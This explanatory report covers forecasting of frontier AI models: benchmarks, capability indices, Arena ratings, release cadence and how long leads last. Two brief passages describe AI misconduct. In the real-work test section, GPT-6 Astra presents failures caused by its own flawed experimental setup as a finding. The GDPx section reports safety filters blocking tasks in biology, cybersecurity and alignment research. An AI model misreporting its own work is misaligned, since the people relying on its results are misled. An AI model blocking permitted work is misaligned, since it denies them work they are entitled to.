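# Forecasting the next frontier AI model and how long it stays ahead

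## What is a frontier model, and why do people forecast the next one?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability publicly known at the time of its release. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write prose, answer chemistry questions, repair software and operate a computer, whereas earlier AI systems mostly did one job each. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023. Current frontier models come mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A new release can change which company leads, what customers pay and which dangers need testing for, so many people try to forecast what the next one will be like.

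### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is, at its core, a language model. It works on tokens, which are chunks of words, and predicts the next token from the ones before it (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). It produces a whole answer by repeating this prediction.

The model acquires this ability in pretraining. The developer runs enormous amounts of text, and often images and sound, through a neural network, a web of simple calculating units. Whenever the prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units. These strengths are the model's weights, or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, says that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that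 developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which holds a lot of information but is awkward to use. It may well continue a question with more questions, because lists of questions on the web continue that way.

Post-training turns the base model into something useful. Developers first train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Then they use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and penalises it for bad ones. The reward can come from people's judgments or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic checks such as running a program's tests.

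Most companies don't publish the details of how they build their models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) is an exception, and documents the development of six models from pretraining to deployment. For the largest, the developers used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. They then merged the specialists' weights into one model and fine-tuned it further. According to the RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, developers in 2022 used one short sequence of post-training steps, large-scale reinforcement learning became central only in 2025, and merging specialists followed in 2026. Anyone who forecasts the next model from the last one's recipe has to account for such changes.

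The change in 2025 came from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, was the first well-known one. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. An ordinary model answered "sugar cube" and produced a made-up justification. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues before answering "coffee bean". The extra steps use more computing power for each question.

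Developers also differ in whether they release a model's weights, the parameters it learns in training. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or modify it. One example is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and sell access. They can withdraw those models later, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

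### Training compute and version numbers

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. The research group Epoch AI counts only the final training run, which excludes earlier experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 reportedly went to experiments. Developers seldom publish a model's training compute. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 above 10^25 FLOP and looks for other models that may be in that class by checking for benchmark scores at least as good as GPT-4's. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports a chip count for GPT-6 Astra from the head of Nvidia, which made the chips, but the count can't be converted to FLOP without knowing how long they ran.

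Up to GPT-4, the version number was a fair guide to compute, because OpenAI used about 100 times more for each whole number. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP, which Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* equates to running a standard laptop for 30 million years. GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, according to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5.

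Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a sudden increase in how much performance developers could gain from each unit of post-training compute. Developers previously used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models let them cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch's rough illustration, the cost of pretraining a model fell from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training still cost $2 million.

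The step in ability was still large, even with less compute. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete half the time. Epoch AI reports that this length grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

Companies choose their models' version numbers. A version number shows the order of models within one line and suggests how important the company thinks a release is. It doesn't show a model's size. In 2024, Meta released eight text models under the name Llama 3, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. It also doesn't show whether the name refers to a single model. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes GPT-5 as a family of models plus a router that picks one for each request. Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at a "GPT-5". A model with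 a higher number can also score lower than an earlier one. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points below GPT-6.1 Sol on a coding index, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a report by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models.

### Benchmarks and leaderboards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) reports scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 91.8% for o1 at the end of 2024, compared with an estimated 89.8% for human experts. A model's score is meaningful only if the answers were not in its training data, as UT Austin's teaching slides, *How models are made*, warn in their main points.

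A leaderboard ranks models by their results. On Arena, a public website, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a rating formula borrowed from chess converts the votes into points. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1,503. Under the chess formula, a 24-point gap means that Gemini 4 Carbon would win only about 53 votes in 100 against Claude Fable 5.2.

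### Waiting for GPT-5 and Llama 3

In 2023 it was much clearer who led. GPT-4 had nearly doubled GPT-3's score on MMLU, and it stayed ahead for a long time. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* that the way to improve a model also seemed simple that year, which was to make it bigger and use more data and compute. People therefore commonly expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Many thought it might arrive as early as November 2023, but it came in August 2025.

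Llama 3 was the other model people were waiting for in early 2024. Meta let anyone download its Llama models, so a strong one would improve what every small company and university could run for itself. Both expectations were based on the idea that the next big release would set a new standard that every other developer would then have to meet.

### What people forecast, and what they use it for

A forecast about the next frontier model can concern its release date, the scores it will get, or which company will lead after the release, and each of these questions needs different evidence.

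The release date depends on decisions inside one company, and sometimes even the company doesn't know it. In late August 2026, OpenAI's leaders would not estimate how new safeguards would affect the launch of GPT-6 Astra, according to a press report reproduced on the web page *GPT 6*. OpenAI announced the model on 3 September. Benchmark scores are more regular, since they tend to climb from one release to the next. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, leading models scored 49% in October 2024, about 75% in August 2025 and 97% in July 2026, according to Kaliaperumal's table.

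To predict who will be first, a forecaster needs to be right about every rival at once. In late October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 58, on Artificial Analysis' composite index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, enough to pass Claude Opus 5.5, but it came second because Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 in the meantime. A forecaster who had predicted OpenAI's gain exactly could still have been wrong about who would be first. There may also be no single leader. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first on Epoch AI's own index in October.

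Rival developers must decide what to train and when to stop training and release. In Epoch's account of GPT-5, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, customers were waiting, and a larger pretraining run would have taken months, so OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released that.

Buyers have to choose between signing a contract now and waiting, and in autumn 2026 they had reason to wait. On 9 November, Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* that Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.2 at 20% below the price of GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6.2 Astra, also at 20% below GPT-6 Astra's price. It found that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra, then less than three months old, at about 15% of the cost per task.

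Investors want to know whether a lead will last long enough to pay for itself. The press report on GPT-6 Astra said that the industry measures technical leads in weeks, and that even a short disruption to the launch could affect revenue expectations. Epoch AI's review of 2025 similarly concludes that competitors follow so closely that a company can hardly keep a market advantage unless it keeps improving.

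Governments face what the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evidence dilemma". If they legislate early, they may choose measures that don't work, and if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. Forecasts give them some extra time. Epoch AI, for instance, projects how many models will exceed given levels of training compute up to 2030, with cautious, middle and aggressive scenarios. This helps governments estimate how many developers a rule based on such a level would cover. It also matters how quickly open-weight models catch up. Epoch expects abilities that appear at the frontier to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

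Safety researchers use forecasts to decide which dangers to test for and to estimate how much time they have. Before GPT-5 was released, the forum post *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* argued that if the model could not do AI research itself, progress would slow for a while afterwards, because spending on training could not keep growing so fast. Researchers who agreed could plan longer projects, while those who expected GPT-5 to speed up research had to put urgent safeguards first.

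### Two ways to reset a benchmark

People often say that a new model "resets" the benchmarks. They can mean that it raises the score other models must beat, or that it scores so high that the benchmark is no longer useful for telling strong models apart, which is called saturation.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to discover the rules. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on it, almost four times the previous record of 7.8%, which still left rivals plenty of room to improve. Later that summer, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. With almost no room left for improvement, there was little point in forecasting the next model's score on ARC-AGI-3.

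When a test saturates, evaluators have to replace it, which makes new models harder to compare with older ones. Most benchmarks on which GPT-3 could score at all were saturated before GPT-5 came out. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from its index in its update of 4 September 2026 because the test had saturated. Replacing tests can also change how large a lead appears. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index with harder tests in October, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model went from 3 points to 12. Much of that increase is presumably due to the change of tests, so a forecast of a lead needs to name which version of the index it uses.

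In early December 2026, the leading public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They rank first and second on Artificial Analysis' index, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that they also top Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is close behind on Artificial Analysis' index and led Arena in late November.

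## How is it decided which model is best?

No official body decides which model is best, so anyone who names a leader is usually relying on Artificial Analysis, Arena or Epoch AI. Artificial Analysis averages test scores, Arena counts which of two answers people prefer, and Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each test along with the ability of each model. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was first on Artificial Analysis' index and seventh on Arena. Both rankings can be correct because they measure different things.

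### Epoch's index: ability against difficulty

Models don't all take the same tests. If one model has results on tests A and B, and another has results on B and C, a plain average favours whichever model took the easier pair. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by using the tests that models have in common. In this example, the scores on B show how the two models compare, which helps to estimate how hard A and C are.

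Epoch AI does the calculation with a logistic function, which is an S-shaped curve. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, s. The score a model should get on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases.

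Suppose an invented benchmark has a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.2. GPT-5 has a capability of 150, so s × (C − D) is 0.2 × (−5), or −1, and its expected score is 27%. A model at 160 should get 73%, and a model at 170 should get 95%. One extra point of capability adds about five percentage points to the score near the middle of the curve, but less than one between 170 and 171. If the slope were 0.05 instead, the three models would get 44%, 56% and 68%. The benchmark would then separate models over a wider range, but each point of capability near the middle would change the score less.

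Epoch AI uses the formula to work backwards from scores to capabilities. A score of 80% on the invented benchmark implies a capability of about 162, but another benchmark might imply 158 for the same model. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values whose predicted scores come closest to the actual scores overall, so nobody has to set the difficulties by hand.

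The fit gives more weight to benchmarks that carry more information, and a score carries less information where the curve is flatter. On the invented benchmark, an error of two percentage points shifts a model's estimated capability by about 0.6 points if the model scores 80%, but by about two points if it scores 95%.

The formula alone doesn't determine the capability scale. Epoch AI could add ten to every capability and difficulty, or stretch the scale and flatten the slopes to match, without changing the expected scores. It therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius uses the freezing and boiling points of water.

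Only differences between ECI values are meaningful. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, METR's measure of task length. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, a one-point lead equals about 26 days of progress.

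Epoch AI acknowledges some weaknesses in its method. A model needs only four benchmark results to get an ECI score. Some results come from the developers themselves, who may publish the flattering ones, so Epoch AI adds its own tests and results from independent leaderboards. Developers can also train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. Some evidence suggests that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the ECI understates how far behind those models are. A very specialised model can also get a low ECI even if it is excellent at its speciality.

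### A lead that changed hands without a new release

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Epoch AI announced that it led the ECI, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. A few weeks later, Epoch AI's table had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, at 161.29 to Claude Fable 5's 161.00, though neither company had released anything to cause the switch.

A model's overall score can change even if nobody has retested it, because Epoch AI refits its whole statistical model whenever new results come in. A new model's result on an old benchmark changes the estimate of how hard that benchmark is, which changes the overall scores of every other model that took it.

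The uncertainty was also far larger than the gap. Claude Fable 5's confidence interval, the range of values reasonably consistent with the data, ran from 158.16 to 169.22, and GPT-5.5 Pro's ran from 158.43 to 170.30. Both intervals extend much further above the model's estimated score than below it, presumably because strong models score near the maximum on many benchmarks, and such scores are compatible with almost any higher capability.

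Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are indistinguishable. GPT-5 has an interval of 147.33 to 156.34 in the same table, even though Epoch AI sets its score at 150 by definition. Some of the width must then come from uncertainty about the scale as a whole, which would move all the models up or down together without changing the differences between them. The difference between two models may therefore be known more precisely than either score. But 0.29 points is about a week of progress at the frontier, and it's hard to treat that as a real lead when the earlier one-point lead had just vanished.

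Later scores moved by more than this. Lee reported GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By 23 October, Mantell and Stewart had them at 169 and 166. The order was the same, but a forecast of "above 167" for GPT-6 Astra would have been wrong on the first reading and right on the second.

### Arena: turning votes into ratings

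Arena doesn't need tests with right answers, only its visitors' votes, including votes for a tie. To turn these into ratings, it fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking things that people have compared in pairs. Each model gets a rating, R, and the chance that model A beats model B is:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with the opponent in place of the benchmark and the opponent's rating in place of the benchmark's difficulty. Chess organisations update a player's rating after each game, whereas Arena fits its ratings to all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter.

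Only the gap between two ratings affects the prediction:

| Rating gap | Votes the higher-rated model should win |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 in 100 |
| 24 | 53 in 100 |
| 50 | 57 in 100 |
| 100 | 64 in 100 |
| 200 | 76 in 100 |
| 400 | 91 in 100 |

The 24-point row is the late-November gap between first and seventh place.

Small gaps take a lot of votes to establish. If two models met only each other, it would take about 800 votes to be reasonably sure that a 24-point gap was not luck, and more than 18,000 for a five-point gap. Arena can also use indirect evidence. If model A usually beats C and C usually beats B, then A would probably beat B. This works only if a single number describes each model well. A model that people love for poetry and dislike for programming gets a rating somewhere in between, depending on what visitors happened to ask that month.

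People may also vote for an answer because it is long or nicely laid out. Arena tries to correct for this with "style control", which adds terms to the Bradley-Terry model for differences between the two answers in length and formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. The fit estimates how much these features affect votes, and the ratings exclude that effect.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, a gap of about 70 rating points, and A's answers are usually longer. If Arena estimates from the votes across all models that this much extra length is worth 30 points, style control subtracts them, leaving A with a lead of 40 points, or about 56% of the votes. When Arena introduced style control in August 2024, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

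Even with style control, voters who don't know the subject may prefer a confident wrong answer to a cautious right one, and the correction for length may penalise a model whose longer answers are more useful. Companies have also been able to try several private variants on Arena before choosing which to publish. The ratings are good evidence of what Arena's visitors prefer, but weaker evidence of which model will solve a hard problem that few visitors could judge.

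### The Artificial Analysis index: an average of chosen tests

For the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the firm runs each model on a set of tests and averages the results. Most tests give a percentage, but some give a chess-style rating, which Artificial Analysis converts by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A rating of 1,500 becomes 0.5, or 50%. A gain of 100 rating points therefore adds five percentage points on that test. If nine tests counted equally, it would add a little over half a point to the index.

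An average like this doesn't use estimates of how difficult the tests are. Whoever builds it decides which tests to include and how much each counts, and these decisions can determine which model ranks first. For example, if model A scores 80, 60 and 40 on three tests and model B scores 70, 55 and 52, A leads by 60 to 59 with equal weights. If the third test counts double, B leads by about 57 to 55.

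Something similar happened in September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on the 1st and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), a French comparison, found that other comparisons all reported a 66–61 win for Anthropic, based on an outdated version of the index. On the version current at the time, the two models were tied at 53. After the October rebuild, GPT-6 Astra's score became 57. It had thus scored 61, 53 and 57 in about two months, and none of these differences reflected a change in what the model could do.

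Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' ranking of 17 November with 65 points, according to O'Shei (2026) in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*. GPT-6.2 Astra gained five points to reach 62, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 59.

### Effort settings and test conditions

Developers let customers choose how much work a reasoning model does on an answer, and this setting can change the model's score by much more than a three-point lead. On the Artificial Analysis index, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57 at the maximum setting, 55 at the next two, 52 at medium and 43 at low. Claude Opus 5.5 would beat GPT-6 Astra by two points with both at their top settings, but those scores don't show how well either model performs for a customer who runs it on low effort to save money.

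The ECI doesn't show this variation because it estimates one capability per model. Epoch AI's table lists GPT-5.2 at low, medium, high and extra-high effort, and gives all four entries the same score of 153.75. This is convenient for tracking progress over years but makes the index less useful for choosing an effort setting.

High effort is also slow and expensive. O'Shei reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to reach its score of 65. It produced 275 million tokens across nine sets of tests, almost four times the median for competing systems. O'Shei thinks this suits work that can run overnight, such as checking software or searching through legal documents, but not work where a person is waiting for a reply. The best model for that person may well be one ranked third or fourth on the index. Le Recul called the September models' maximum setting, which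 is the one everybody tests, the worst buy in both companies' catalogues.

The companies that host a model can also affect its score. The news site The Decoder describes hosts that cut answers short, allow fewer tokens than they advertise or pass on the wrong settings. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that scores on one benchmark differed by 23 percentage points between its own service and standard interfaces. These problems tend to be worse for newer models, so scores are least reliable in the days after a release, when most people are looking at them.

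Evaluators sometimes can't run the whole test. OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench, citing infrastructure challenges. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be from 67% to 71%, depending on how it did on the other 23. The scores of rival frontier models often differ by less than that.

### Different tests, different winners

In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a benchmark meant to cover the kinds of work where the strongest models are worth the most money. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe 206 tasks from 14 specialised suppliers in 11 fields, including chip design, law, biology, quantitative trading and software engineering. They deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate. They argue that top models already aren't worth their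 price for many jobs, so a benchmark weighted by each industry's share of the economy would largely test work where using a frontier model makes little difference.

GDPx and the Artificial Analysis index disagree about first place:

| Model | Artificial Analysis index | GDPx |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 16.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 19.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 12% |

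The gap between the top two models on GDPx could well be chance. If every task counted equally and was graded pass or fail, 19.3% would be about 40 of the 206 tasks and 16.4% about 34, a difference of six. Both models' lead over Gemini 4 Carbon is more convincing, and it fits Kan and colleagues' view that the top Anthropic and OpenAI models are clearly ahead of the rest.

They also publish a second leaderboard because Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have safety filters that sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research, which lowers their scores. The second leaderboard drops these three fields and gives partial credit in law and finance, where the main one gives credit only for complete success. Kan and colleagues think either version could be the "correct" one. A biologist whose requests the filter blocks can't use the ability behind it, so the main leaderboard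 is the better guide for them. A government that wants to know what a model could do if somebody got around the filter should care more about the ability itself, but the second leaderboard doesn't measure that ability in the fields it drops.

Gemini 4 Carbon's results show how much preference and performance can differ. It led Arena in late November but was fifth on GDPx. Its sibling Gemini 4 Neon, which some users on social media were calling the best model in the world, was sixth. Kan and colleagues argue that most of these users don't have problems hard enough to push the top models to their limits, so their opinions mostly reflect which model is pleasant to work with. They describe OpenAI's latest models as extremely unpleasant to work with. Their explanation is plausible, though they are defending their own benchmark, and it's sensible to want a pleasant model for a lot of everyday work.

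Different models can lead in different fields on the same index. Epoch AI calculates separate ECI scores for mathematics and software engineering, using only the benchmarks in each field. These scores use the same scale as the general score, so a model that scores 170 in mathematics does as well there as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Its two-point general lead averaged a large advantage in mathematics with a disadvantage in software engineering. A software company that chose GPT-6 Astra because it topped the ECI would have chosen the weaker of the two models for its work.

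Other measures of the same two models also give mixed results. Improvado, a marketing-data company that compared them in September, noted that Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on Arena's separate leaderboard for agents, but with overlapping error bars.

The newer pair show a similar pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra led Artificial Analysis's robotics test, scoring 79 to Claude Fable 5.2's 75, and its test of building interactive 3D scenes, which people rate. It also came first on a test of scientific research workflows, but was behind Claude Fable 5.2 on physics reasoning and factual knowledge. It scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra on the firm's coding index, although its overall score was five points higher.

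### A test on real work

Benchmarks mostly leave out work that is hard to grade, which is a large part of most jobs. Epoch AI tried to measure the difference between benchmarks and real work by giving models its own staff's work.

The October 2026 round had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research project design. Mantell and Stewart say each of six models got roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

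Epoch AI graded the model's work against the requirements it would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 65% means the work met 65% of these requirements. It doesn't mean that 65% of the job is ready to automate, since the model may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones. Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task.

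Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place in October with 65%. Multiple-choice tests would not reveal the kinds of mistakes they made. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Claude Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. Hong and colleagues point out that a manager would have rejected each of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision. The models did better on clearly defined jobs. Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt.

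In November, Hong reported results for six models, including the newly released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two of the Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied for first on the ECI, but on the work tasks Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

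A 17-point gap is large for two models that tie on the ECI. Some caution is reasonable, because the test has only 11 tasks. A complete failure on one task where a model would normally get 65% lowers its average by six points, so three unlucky failures could produce a gap of this size. The tasks also come from one small research organisation that cares a lot about charts and careful writing. Still, the result is what one would expect if the ECI mostly measures performance on well-defined problems and the two models differ mainly in judgment. For an employer with work like Epoch's, the 17-point gap is probably more relevant than the tie.

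### Making "best model" checkable

A claim that a model is the best can be checked only if it names the measure, its version and the date the result was read. In September 2026, "Claude Fable 5.1 leads the Artificial Analysis index" was true of one version of the index but not the next. The claim should also give the exact model and its effort setting, since GPT-6 Astra's score varied by 14 points between settings. It should also say if the model refuses some of the tasks or if its developer ran the test.

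The size of the lead matters as much as the order. Anyone can look up whether GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort, scored 57 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index. Whether it is the smartest model in the world is harder to settle, because people could cite its mathematics score as evidence for the claim and its software score as evidence against it.

People who write forecasting questions must settle these details before anyone knows the scores. Suppose someone had asked in spring 2026 which company would lead the ECI that summer. The answer would have been Anthropic based on Epoch's June announcement, but OpenAI, by 0.29 points, based on the later table. With scores rounded to whole numbers, the two companies would have tied at 161.

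## How often do new frontier models appear, and how long does each stay first?

From January to mid-November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta together released a new flagship model about every two weeks. First place on Epoch's index changed far less often. A model that reaches first place typically stays there for about seven weeks. From late 2024 until June 2026, the model that replaced it came from the same company more often than not.

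### Seven flagships in 2024, 23 in 2026

The table lists the models each company offered for the hardest work, with one entry per name. It leaves out small, fast models, such as Google's Flash series, and the "Pro" versions of OpenAI's models, which use more computing power on each answer. Most dates come from Epoch AI's data. "By" before a date means the model had appeared in a published ranking or report by then.

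| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 (28 May) | | | |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (14 Mar), GPT-4 Turbo (Nov) | Claude 2 (11 Jul), Claude 2.1 (21 Nov) | PaLM 2 (17 May), Gemini 1.0 Pro (13 Dec) | LLaMA (24 Feb), Llama 2 (18 Jul) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (13 May), o1 (preview 12 Sep) | Claude 3 Opus (29 Feb), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (14 May) | Llama 3 (18 Apr), Llama 3.1 405B (23 Jul) |
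| Jan–Jun 2025 | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), o3 (16 Apr) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Claude Opus 4 (22 May) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 Feb), Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 Mar) | Llama 4 (5 Apr) |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (13 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Claude Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Claude Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov) | |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr) | Claude Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Claude Fable 5 (9 Jun) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb) | Muse Spark (8 Apr) |
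| Jul–Nov 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6.1 Sol (by 23 Oct), GPT-6.2 Astra (by 17 Nov) | Claude Opus 5 (24 Jul), Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Opus 5.5 (by 23 Oct), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | Gemini 4 Argon (13 Oct), Gemini 4 Carbon (by 17 Nov), Gemini 4 Neon (by 18 Nov) | Muse Spark 1.1 (9 Jul), 1.2 (5 Aug), 1.3 (by 3 Sep) |

That makes eight flagships in 2023, seven in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 23 in 2026 up to 18 November.

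OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now each release a new whole-number generation roughly once a year. OpenAI used to take more than two years. GPT-4 came 1,020 days after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came 877 days after GPT-4. GPT-6 Astra came 392 days after GPT-5, with six numbered releases in between, so OpenAI released a model every 56 days on average during that period. Anthropic took 383 days to go from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Fable 5, and Google took 329 days to go from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon.

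The next table gives the average number of days between one flagship and the next. It separates the gaps before and after each company's latest flagship as of GPT-5's launch on 7 August 2025.

| Company | Average gap before | Average gap since | Longest gap since |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 146 | 52 | 98 |
| Anthropic | 126 | 46 | 73 |
| Google | 170 | 121 | 238 |
| Meta | 193 | 129 | 368 |

Some of this acceleration is only a change in naming. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a better model of the same name. The second version scored 4.3 points higher on Epoch's index, a larger gain than OpenAI made between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI also revised GPT-4o in August and November 2024 without renaming it. In 2026, the companies would almost certainly have given these updates new version numbers.

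Companies also develop more model lines in parallel. Anthropic's 46-day average includes both Opus and Fable models, but Fable 5.1 came 84 days after the previous Fable model, and Fable 5.2 came 69 days after that. OpenAI similarly took about 75 days to get from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and released GPT-6.1 Sol in between.

### Better models without a new pretraining run

Even so, most of the change is real, and it comes from how developers now improve their models. When each big improvement needed a bigger base model, releases could come no faster than pretraining runs. Developers can now apply reinforcement learning for reasoning to a base model they already have, release the model when the results are good enough, and keep training it for the next release.

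The index scores fit this account. OpenAI gained 2.6 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, before it had reasoning models. It gained 11 points within the GPT-5 series, in the 11 months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. That is almost half the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which took well over two years.

Developers rarely publish which of their releases share a base model, so some of these point releases may have involved new pretraining. There is at least a hint that GPT-6 Astra's whole-number name reflects new pretraining. OpenAI's launch page credits the model to years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for it as for GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher price could mean that the model is larger and so costs more to run, or that OpenAI thought customers would pay more.

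Google had more trouble with its large models than with its small ones. In July 2026 it announced a move to monthly releases, and Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* took this as a sign that business customers no longer accept one or two new models a year. But the monthly releases that summer were small models. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported on 3 September that Gemini 3.5 Pro, which chief executive Sundar Pichai had promised for June, still hadn't appeared. By then Google's small models had overtaken its flagship on Epoch's index, where Gemini 3.7 Flash, from August, scored 157 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, scored just under 155.

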